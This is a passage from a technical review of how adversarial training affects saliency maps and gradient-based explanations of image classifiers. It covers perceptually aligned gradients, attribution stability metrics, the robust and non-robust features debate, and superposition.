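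### Gradients that resemble the object

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained standard and robust models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad classes. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel, only clipping and rescaling the values for display. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object. A term shared by all the logits can't explain this difference, because it cancels out in the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen a similar effect in digit and character classifiers trained with a penalty on large input gradients.

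Tsipras and colleagues also changed images step by step along the gradient to raise the loss, going much further than the perturbations used in training. The results looked like noisy copies of the originals when the model was standard, but often like pictures of another class when it was robust. Researchers now call gradients like the robust model's "perceptually aligned", meaning they resemble features people see as belonging to the class. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as "only exploratory".

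Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for the same effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x + \eta)]$$

The average of a network's predictions over noisy copies of an image $x$ can change only slowly as $x$ changes, which makes it possible to prove that the label stays the same within a certain distance of $x$. Kaur and colleagues applied this averaging to a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures but never on adversarial ones. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen class. The altered photographs took on visible features of that class, much as they did with an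 adversarially trained network. Pictures generated from a random starting image were less coherent, and one attempt at a solar dish produced several overlapping dishes.

Either side of the dispute could cite this result. The gradient that Kaur and colleagues followed was that of the smoothed logit for the target class $t$, which they estimated from 20 noisy copies:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[S_t(x + \eta)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla S_t(x + \eta)] \approx \frac{1}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \nabla S_t(x + \eta_k)$$

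The plain input gradient of a smoothed model equals the SmoothGrad map of the unsmoothed network. The improvement can therefore be explained as smoothing repairing the model or as averaging repairing the map. However, the underlying network was not quite a standard model, because it had trained on noisy images.

Gradients can look aligned with an image even when a model is not very robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with several perturbation budgets. The network with the smallest budget, which let each pixel value change by up to 1/255 of its range, had gradients that, to the eye, matched the images well. It classified 90.95 per cent of ordinary images correctly, about the same as the standard model's 90.88 per cent. Under an attack eight times larger than its training budget, its accuracy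 was only 4.5 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for a network trained against attacks of that size.

A larger training budget can also make heatmaps worse. Aggarwal and colleagues used heatmaps to draw boxes around birds in photographs. The box was accurate for 60.4 per cent of images with a standard model, 77.9 per cent with the smallest of three training budgets and 69.9 per cent with the largest. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) likewise reports that alignment is highest at an intermediate level of robustness.

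### Which attribution methods benefit

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, cautions that claims about robust models matching human vision rest mostly on visualisations. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared standard and robust versions of five architectures quantitatively, applying up to nine attribution methods to 2,000 ImageNet pictures per network. One test checked whether the map's brightest pixel fell inside a box a person had drawn around the object. Another drew a box from the map and measured how well it overlapped with the person's box.

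Robust models did significantly better on both tests with the input gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by removing pixels in many combinations. The other methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM, showed no significant difference. For most images, the maps from Grad-CAM-type methods looked much the same for standard and robust models.

The comparison also included two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images using AdvProp. Their saliency maps located objects better than those of the standard ResNet-50 but not as well as those of the robust one. Their accuracy was about 77 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the standard network and 56 per cent for the robust one, so the maps can improve somewhat without a loss of accuracy.

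These tests measure how well a saliency map matches a person's idea of where the object is. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail both tests.

### Similar maps from different architectures

In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's architecture determines what its saliency maps look like. If it does, two networks with the same architecture should have similar maps however they were trained. They used three architectures, three image datasets and six attribution methods. They trained each architecture in two ordinary and two adversarial ways, then calculated the rank correlation between different networks' maps of the same image.

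Maps from adversarially trained networks correlated strongly with one another, even across architectures, but not with maps from standard networks of the same architecture. Santos and colleagues conclude that the training approach matters more than the architecture. Their detailed results support the narrower conclusion that adversarial training specifically makes the maps converge. For every method except Grad-CAM, standard networks with different architectures had less similar maps, even when they were trained the same way.

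They also outlined the objects in 1,200 photographs and compared the average importance of pixels inside and outside the outlines. Adversarial training raised the ratio of object importance to background importance for every method except Guided Backprop. In the integrated-gradients maps they examined most closely, the ratio rose mainly because background pixels scored lower.

Moayeri and colleagues reported that adversarial training makes models relatively more sensitive to backgrounds. Santos and colleagues question that finding because it came without uncertainty estimates. If the finding is right, though, the robust models' maps could understate how much the background matters.

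### Sparser maps and steadier maps

To measure sparsity, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. With the absolute scores of $d$ pixels sorted from smallest to largest, so that $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest, the index is

$$G(v) = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

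The Gini index of a saliency map is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when a few pixels out of many have nearly all the importance. A four-pixel map with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 has an index of 0.75. The index doesn't measure whether the high-scoring pixels are the right ones.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet pictures that standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, then compared each network's gradient maps from before and after. The average rank correlation between the maps was about 36 times as high for the robust models as for the standard ones. This ratio mainly reflects how unstable the standard models' maps were. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the standard models' average was at most about 0.03, so the noise left almost nothing of the original ranking.

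They also varied settings that users of attribution methods often choose arbitrarily. When they increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad from 50 to as many as 800, the robust models' maps hardly changed, while the standard models' maps changed noticeably more. Another method, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the prediction. When they varied the number of search steps, the robust models' maps were 1.4 times as consistent as the standard models' maps.

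Robust models did not produce consistently more stable maps with LIME and occlusion. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training made the models robust to small changes in individual pixels, whereas these methods cover whole regions of the image. The gain in stability therefore depends on how the attribution method probes the network.

Bansal and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad made a standard ResNet-50's maps look more like the plain gradient maps of the robust version. With enough noisy copies of the image, the structural similarity between the two maps rose by up to about 40 per cent on average. They warn that cleaning up a map can hide real differences between networks.

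### Three ways of training the same network

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi measured all of these properties except resemblance to the object on the same networks. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they trained a standard network, a robust one, and a robust one with a component that smooths its internal activations. They averaged their measurements over 1,000 randomly chosen test images that all three networks classified correctly.

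The table gives their results for the plain input gradient. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, and lower scores are better.

| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
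| Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| **ImageNette** | | | |
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
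| Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. On ImageNette, it lowered accuracy by 25 points and barely changed the sparsity, perhaps because the training perturbations were about 25 times smaller. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), however, reports sparser maps on ImageNette with little or no loss of accuracy, using a different architecture and modified forms of adversarial training.

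Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, kept only noisy versions with the same predicted label, and compared the saliency maps by structural similarity. Robust networks had more stable maps than standard ones on all three datasets by this measure, but did worse on all three by relative output stability. With integrated gradients, the relative output stability score also worsened, from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST and from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10.

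### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues suspected that sharp fluctuations inside the network were making the gradient unstable. An early layer of an image network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. The extra component takes this stack $A$ and computes

$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \text{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

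Here $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ blurs each grid slightly by averaging neighbouring values, with more weight on the nearest. $\text{Conv}_{1 \times 1}$ then mixes the blurred grids at each position, using learned weights. Adding the result to the original stack lets the network keep fine detail. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual.

Smoothing made the maps steadier still under random noise and kept nearly all of their sparsity. For the input gradient, it reversed about two thirds of the deterioration in relative output stability on Fashion-MNIST and about four fifths on ImageNette, but only 0.01 of the 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ImageNette fell by another 4 points. Placing the smoothing component deeper in the CIFAR-10 network gave slightly worse scores.

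Other filters gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the blur with a median filter lowered the input gradient's score to 10.01, better than the standard network's 11.03. The same filter raised the score for integrated gradients to 11.94, from 9.19 for the robust network without smoothing.

Some of these differences may be too small to mean much. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues give the smoothed network's score as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The gap is nearly as large as the effect of adversarial training, and whether the smoothed network did better or worse than the standard one depends on which figure is used. They also didn't test smoothing without adversarial training, which would have shown the effect of smoothing alone.

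### A steadier output can make the score worse

Relative output stability can get worse even when the map changes less. Suppose a small perturbation changes a standard model's map by 4 units and its logits by 2, for a score of 2. If the same perturbation changes a robust model's map by 1.5 units and its logits by 0.5, the score is 3. The robust model's score is worse because the change in its logits shrinks proportionally more than the change in its map.

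The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much this matters:

$$\frac{\text{score}_{\text{robust}}}{\text{score}_{\text{standard}}} \approx \frac{\text{map change}_{\text{robust}}}{\text{map change}_{\text{standard}}} \times \frac{\text{logit change}_{\text{standard}}}{\text{logit change}_{\text{robust}}}$$

For the input gradient on CIFAR-10, the left-hand side is 2.55 divided by 2.33, or about 1.09. If the robust network's logits moved half as far as the standard network's, the last factor would be 2, and the robust map would have changed about 55 per cent as much as the standard one. A 9 per cent reduction in logit movement would be enough to explain the worse score, as would a 16 per cent reduction on Fashion-MNIST. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages of each image's worst case.

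Adversarial training probably causes larger reductions than that, since it penalises changes in the output that raise the loss. Robust models also tend to be less confident. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. But Bhusal and colleagues don't report the changes in the maps and the logits separately, so the question remains open.

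Sparsity can distort the score too. Agarwal and colleagues defined the measure with percentage changes so that they could compare methods whose importance values have very different ranges. As a result, a rise in a pixel's importance from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. A sparse map has many pixels with importance values close to zero, where a trivial change is a large percentage.

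Structural similarity can have the opposite bias. Where two maps are both almost black, the small constant in its formula dominates, so the similarity is close to 1. Making maps sparser could therefore improve their structural similarity and worsen their relative output stability, even if the stability of the bright pixels didn't change. The rank correlations in *SAM* aren't inflated by black areas in this way, so they are better evidence that robust models' maps are steadier under random noise.

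Deliberate attacks on a saliency map are a harder test than random noise. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps more stable under such attacks too, but the attacks still displaced over a third of the most salient pixels.

### Whether the clearer maps are more faithful

Comparing the faithfulness of maps between models is difficult because the usual scores depend on the model as well as the map. The deletion test blanks out the most salient pixels first and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A lower average probability is supposed to mean a better map. The insertion test adds the most salient pixels first to a blank picture, so a higher average is supposed to be better. Nourelahi and colleagues found that robust models always scored better on deletion and standard models always scored better on insertion. Robust models have lower confidence to begin with,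 which improves their deletion scores and worsens their insertion scores regardless of the map. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88.

Bhusal and colleagues used a more careful test called ROAD, which fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours and gives better maps higher scores. For the input gradient, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. For integrated gradients, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. Some of these gains could also come from the models, since a network that performs badly when any pixels are missing would score higher even with a random map.

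Another check is whether models behave as their saliency maps suggest. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, noticed that robust models' maps mainly followed the outlines of objects. If those maps are faithful, robust models should cope better than standard ones when textures change but outlines remain. Zhang and Zhu repainted test images in other artistic styles and, among the images each network had originally classified correctly, counted how many it still got right. For comparison, they included a standard network deliberately trained less well, so that its accuracy on ordinary images was closer to the robust network's.

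| Network | Tiny ImageNet: ordinary pictures | Tiny ImageNet: still right after repainting | Caltech-256: ordinary pictures | Caltech-256: still right after repainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0% | 7.3% | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Standard, trained less well | 60.4% | 7.2% | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| Robust | 54.4% | 18.8% | 66.4% | 19.8% |

The robust network performed better on both datasets, although its lead over the fully trained standard network was small on Caltech-256. Lower accuracy alone can't explain the advantage, because the less well-trained network didn't have it. This supports the general impression that robust models rely more on outlines, but it doesn't show that any particular saliency map is right.

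### What retraining does to the dispute

These experiments used the same formula for the input gradient on every network, so the differences in sparsity and stability must come from the networks. This is good evidence that fragility is not due to the attribution method alone. The method still matters, because adversarial training made little difference to how well Grad-CAM located objects and did not consistently make LIME more stable.

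Adversarial training produces a different model, whose saliency maps, however clear, can't explain a decision the original model has already made. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Bhusal and colleagues, the retrained model also made about twice as many errors on ordinary images as the standard one.

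## Whether standard models rely on patterns people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for robust models' extra errors that may also explain noisy saliency maps. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it can learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Adversarial training discourages the use of these faint patterns, which makes the model more robust but less accurate. If standard models rely on these patterns, their saliency maps may look like noise because the patterns themselves look like noise to people. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods such as SmoothGrad, which clean up the map, would then hide patterns the model uses.

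### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget $\Delta$ allows:

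$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

They call a useful feature non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose every picture of a cat contains a faint checkerboard that changes pixel values by 0.01, and every picture of a dog contains the same checkerboard with its light and dark squares swapped. Cats and dogs also differ in an outline that changes pixel values by 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat checkerboard into the dog one, so the checkerboard is a non-robust feature. The same attacker can only weaken the outline from 0.5 to 0.48, so the outline is a robust feature. Both patterns predict the label perfectly, so training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor the outline over the checkerboard.

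The definition depends on how much the attacker may change the input, not on what people can see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, mentions an experiment in which people had to choose the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. It reports that, for most of the images, they guessed correctly far more often than chance.

### The relabelling experiment

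Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain non-robust features. They trained a standard network, then perturbed each training image slightly until the network put it in a chosen class. For example, the network might classify a perturbed picture of a dog as a frog, though a person would still see a dog. They labelled that picture "frog", trained a new network from scratch on a whole dataset of such pictures, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every picture of a dog was labelled "frog".

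| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (nine groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10 per cent right on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs. If the test pictures follow the same proportions, answering "dog" every time would get about 58 per cent right.

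The new labels look wrong to a person. When the classes are random, what a picture shows is unrelated to its label, and when every dog is labelled "frog", what it shows is misleading. The new network could therefore learn to recognise real frogs only from the perturbations. If the perturbations had only exploited faults peculiar to the original network, the new network would have learned to look for something that ordinary pictures of frogs don't contain.

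The next-class version also shows which kind of feature the new network relied on more. On CIFAR-10, it gave the correct class for 43.7 per cent of ordinary images and the next class, which is the answer the visible content of its training images taught, for only 16.2 per cent. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 per cent. The robust network's perturbations evidently contained little that could outweigh the visible content.

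### A dataset for robust features

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image $x$, they started from another image chosen at random and altered it until a robust network's last internal layer, $g$, responded to it much as it did to $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

They gave the result the label of $x$ and trained a new network in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.4 per cent. Under a small attack, its accuracy was 48.2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for a standard network and 82.5 per cent for an adversarially trained one. When they built the dataset from a standard network's responses instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8 per cent. The training procedure was ordinary in both cases, so a network's vulnerability depends partly on the data.

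The new dataset does not completely isolate robust features, though. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which a network trained on this dataset kept 42.2 per cent accuracy under a weak attack but only 2.0 per cent under a stronger one. Adversarial training gave 61.6 per cent under the stronger attack. Further tests suggest that the network again relied on non-robust features. A robust feature may be built from many non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again.

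### Perturbations that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argued that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack always shifts it towards the new class, creating a small correlation. Goh calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the next-class version rules this out, because there the feature still indicates the original class after the shift, so learning from it would lower accuracy on ordinary images.

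Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn useful things from another model's ordinary mistakes, and suggested that the new network was copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network could copy only features, since the experiment works across architectures. They added that copied features would not help on ordinary images unless they were predictive.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations with no predictive content at all. He trained ten further networks $f_i$ for the same task and searched for a perturbation that would fool the original network $f$ but none of the others:

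$$\min_\delta\; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other networks predicting the correct class $y$. He then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
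| After training on the relabelled images: correct class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: next class | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations and relied on the visible content instead. The perturbations therefore seem to be exploiting errors specific to the original network. He also built a task with no intrinsically vulnerable directions, which was to tell black squares from white ones, and mislabelled 10 per cent of the training data. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

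Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from predictive features, so fixing a model's errors will not remove its vulnerability. They also think the failure to transfer supports their view, because a perturbation that manipulates a real pattern in the data should fool other networks that have learned the same pattern. This is a fair answer about adversarial examples, but it leaves a problem for saliency maps, because the same network is sensitive to both predictive and meaningless patterns, and its gradient doesn't distinguish between them.

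### How much of the sensitivity is predictive

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. They counted a perturbation as a "bug" if it changed the average output of four other networks, trained in the same way, by very little compared with the usual difference between the two classes. With a cut-off of a tenth of that difference, 64 per cent of successful perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range. The share fell to 40 per cent at 3/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. The measure would wrongly count a predictive pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it, but the trend is clear. It matters here because an input gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal changes.

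Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss was sharply curved around the bugs, but that around perturbations that used predictive features it was about as curved as around ordinary images. Training that favours flatter solutions reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64 to 28 per cent without making the predictive features any harder to manipulate. Since curvature makes gradient maps change, fragile maps may have more to do with bugs than with non-robust features. They did not measure saliency maps, so this is only a suggestion.

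Other recent work supports the claim that standard models use non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59 per cent accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and 82 per cent on X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent. The researchers chose the new classes at random, so leaked robust features may explain part of this accuracy.

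In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without any attack. Among pictures that a standard ResNet-50 had classified correctly and a robust one had not, removing fine detail cut the standard model's accuracy from 100 to 23.7 per cent. Among pictures that only the robust model had classified correctly, a milder filter raised the standard model's accuracy from 0 to 31.8 per cent, so fine detail can mislead a model as well as help it. Selecting pictures this way exaggerates both effects, because accuracy could only fall from 100 per cent or rise from 0. But among pictures that both models had classified correctly, the milder filter reduced the standard model's accuracy only from 100 to 85.1 per cent.

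Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, and they regard these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits what the features reveal about the images, but a classifier trained with labels can still depend on them.

### Many features in few directions

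Another account locates the weakness in how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which works well as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, then reading feature $j$ from the layer's activations $h$ gives

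$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "frog" by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the "frog" reading by 0.5 without changing $a_j$.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features, but was cautious about applying this to real ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) went further, finding that in networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, more superposition made attacks more harmful, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Its evidence for real networks was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few directions from a long learned list, made smaller errors on robust versions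 of a ResNet-18. Less superposition would produce this result, but the activations of robust networks might be easier to approximate for other reasons, such as varying in fewer directions.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlaps between features predict what attacks do. In small networks, the best attacks pointed almost exactly in the directions the overlaps predicted, and when every class had its own direction, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. The correlation between the attacks' predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when this layer had two units for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. Superposition can therefore cause vulnerability, but these results don't show that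 it is the main cause in networks with spare capacity, and Stevinson and colleagues say vulnerability can arise without it.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this account to non-robust features. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. But the strong features were 30 times as large by design, which made them the safer ones to keep.

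Superposition would also affect saliency maps. Taking the gradient of the formula above gives

$$\nabla (v_j^\top h) = \nabla a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (v_j^\top v_i)\, \nabla a_i$$

The map for "frog" would combine the map for the frog feature with faint maps for many unrelated features. It would correctly describe the network's sensitivity, but the pixels it highlighted might not contain anything that predicts frogs.

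### From predictive patterns to a particular map

Mouton and colleagues illustrate non-robust features with gradient maps of a CT slice showing a kidney. The robust model's map stays on the relevant anatomy before and after an attack, while the standard model's map looks like noise and changes after the attack. They say this contrast mirrors the definitions of robust and non-robust features. But interference, bugs and the feature leakage seen on BlockMNIST could also make a map look noisy. The attack also changed the standard model's predicted label, so a change in its map is to be expected.

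The relabelling experiment is relevant to saliency maps because an attack builds its perturbation from a series of gradient steps. If a network can learn from thousands of these perturbations, the gradients must contain predictive information when taken together, but a single map may not show it. Suppose every gradient for "frog" contains the same faint pattern, with random noise ten times as strong on top. The noise would hide the pattern in any one map, but averaging over 5,000 images would reduce the noise about 70-fold, leaving the pattern about seven times as strong as the noise.

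The limited evidence on individual maps is discouraging. If the largest gradients marked predictive patterns, the pixels that had them should have been the most useful to a new network in Shah and colleagues' retraining tests, but for standard models they often weren't. A pattern may not even have its own location in the picture. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified picture onto another picture, the second picture received the same wrong label only 0.17 per cent of the time. The detail had its effect only in combination with the rest of the original picture, and a score for each pixel cannot express that combination.

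Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that demonstrably relied on planted cues. The explanations they tested did not reliably reveal a cue to someone unaware of it, especially when the cue was hard to see, as with a blurred background. Attribution methods could also point to a cue that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanations, and its conclusions about some of them are more favorable.

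A similar design could settle the question for non-robust features. Researchers could add the faint checkerboard to one corner of every training image, matched to the label, and check that swapping its squares changes the trained network's prediction. A map that locates the pattern should highlight that corner, but much less for a network trained with randomly assigned checkerboards. Researchers could then perturb an image so that the map highlights other pixels while the label stays the same, and swap the squares again. If the prediction still depends on the corner as much as before, the new map misrepresents what the model relies on. If the prediction now depends on the newly highlighted pixels instead, the map reflects a real change in what the model relies on.

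Nobody knows the patterns in ordinary photographs in advance, but researchers could still test a saliency map on them by repeating the relabelling experiment and letting the attack change only a tenth of the pixels, either the highest-scoring ones or a random selection. If the map locates predictive patterns, a new network should learn more from changes to the high-scoring pixels. Both sets of changes would have to affect the original network equally strongly, because changing pixels with large gradients moves its output further whether or not they contain anything predictive.

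## Why robust models have clearer gradients

One possible reason a standard model's gradients look like noise is that the model uses faint patterns people cannot see. Three mathematical accounts start instead from robustness and describe its effect on the gradient. One explains why the gradient resembles the image more closely, another why it points towards other realistic images, and the third why it leaves more pixels close to zero. The dispute about fragile maps depends partly on whether robust training changes what a model relies on or only removes a sensitivity that never affected realistic inputs.

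### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier with two classes, whose label is the sign of $w^\top x$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the distance from an input to the boundary between the classes is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

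where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues use the middle expression, with the input gradient in place of $w$, to define the alignment of any model's gradient with its input. In a linear classifier, alignment and distance are the same number. For the input $(3, 4)$, weights of $(1, 0)$ give 3. Weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which point in the same direction as the input, give 5, the largest value possible. The classifier whose label is hardest to change at this input therefore has a gradient that is a scaled copy of the input.

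Adding a bias makes the distance to the boundary differ from the alignment. With weights of $(1, 0)$ and a bias of $-2$, the score for $(3, 4)$ is 1, so the boundary is 1 away, but the alignment is still 3.

Part of the result carries over to deep networks. In a typical ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, and it follows that $S(x) = x^\top \nabla S(x)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the winning logit and its closest rival. The distance to the boundary, estimated from the linear approximation at $x$, then equals the alignment of $g$ with the image. For networks with biases, Etmann and colleagues prove only a bound on this estimated distance $\tilde\rho$:

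$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|g^\top x|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

Here $\beta$ is the biases' contribution to the difference between the two logits. If $\beta$ is small, a distant boundary requires a well-aligned gradient. But a well-aligned gradient doesn't guarantee a distant boundary, as the example with the bias of $-2$ shows.

To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They penalised large loss gradients to different degrees rather than using adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. But within any one ImageNet network, they saw no relation between an image's distance and its alignment. The product $x^\top \nabla S$ was negative about as often as it was positive, so the gradient was about as likely to resemble a photographic negative of the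 picture as the picture itself. The alignment measure ignores the sign and counts both as aligned.

Across individual MNIST images, distance and alignment were closely related, but the median alignment levelled off once the median distance reached about 2.4. Up to that point, $g^\top x$ accounted for nearly all of the difference between the logits; beyond it, the share fell below half. On ImageNet, the share instead rose from about 40 per cent to almost 100 per cent as the networks became more robust. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made these networks closer to linear. If so, the gradient would also be a better summary of how they compute their scores.

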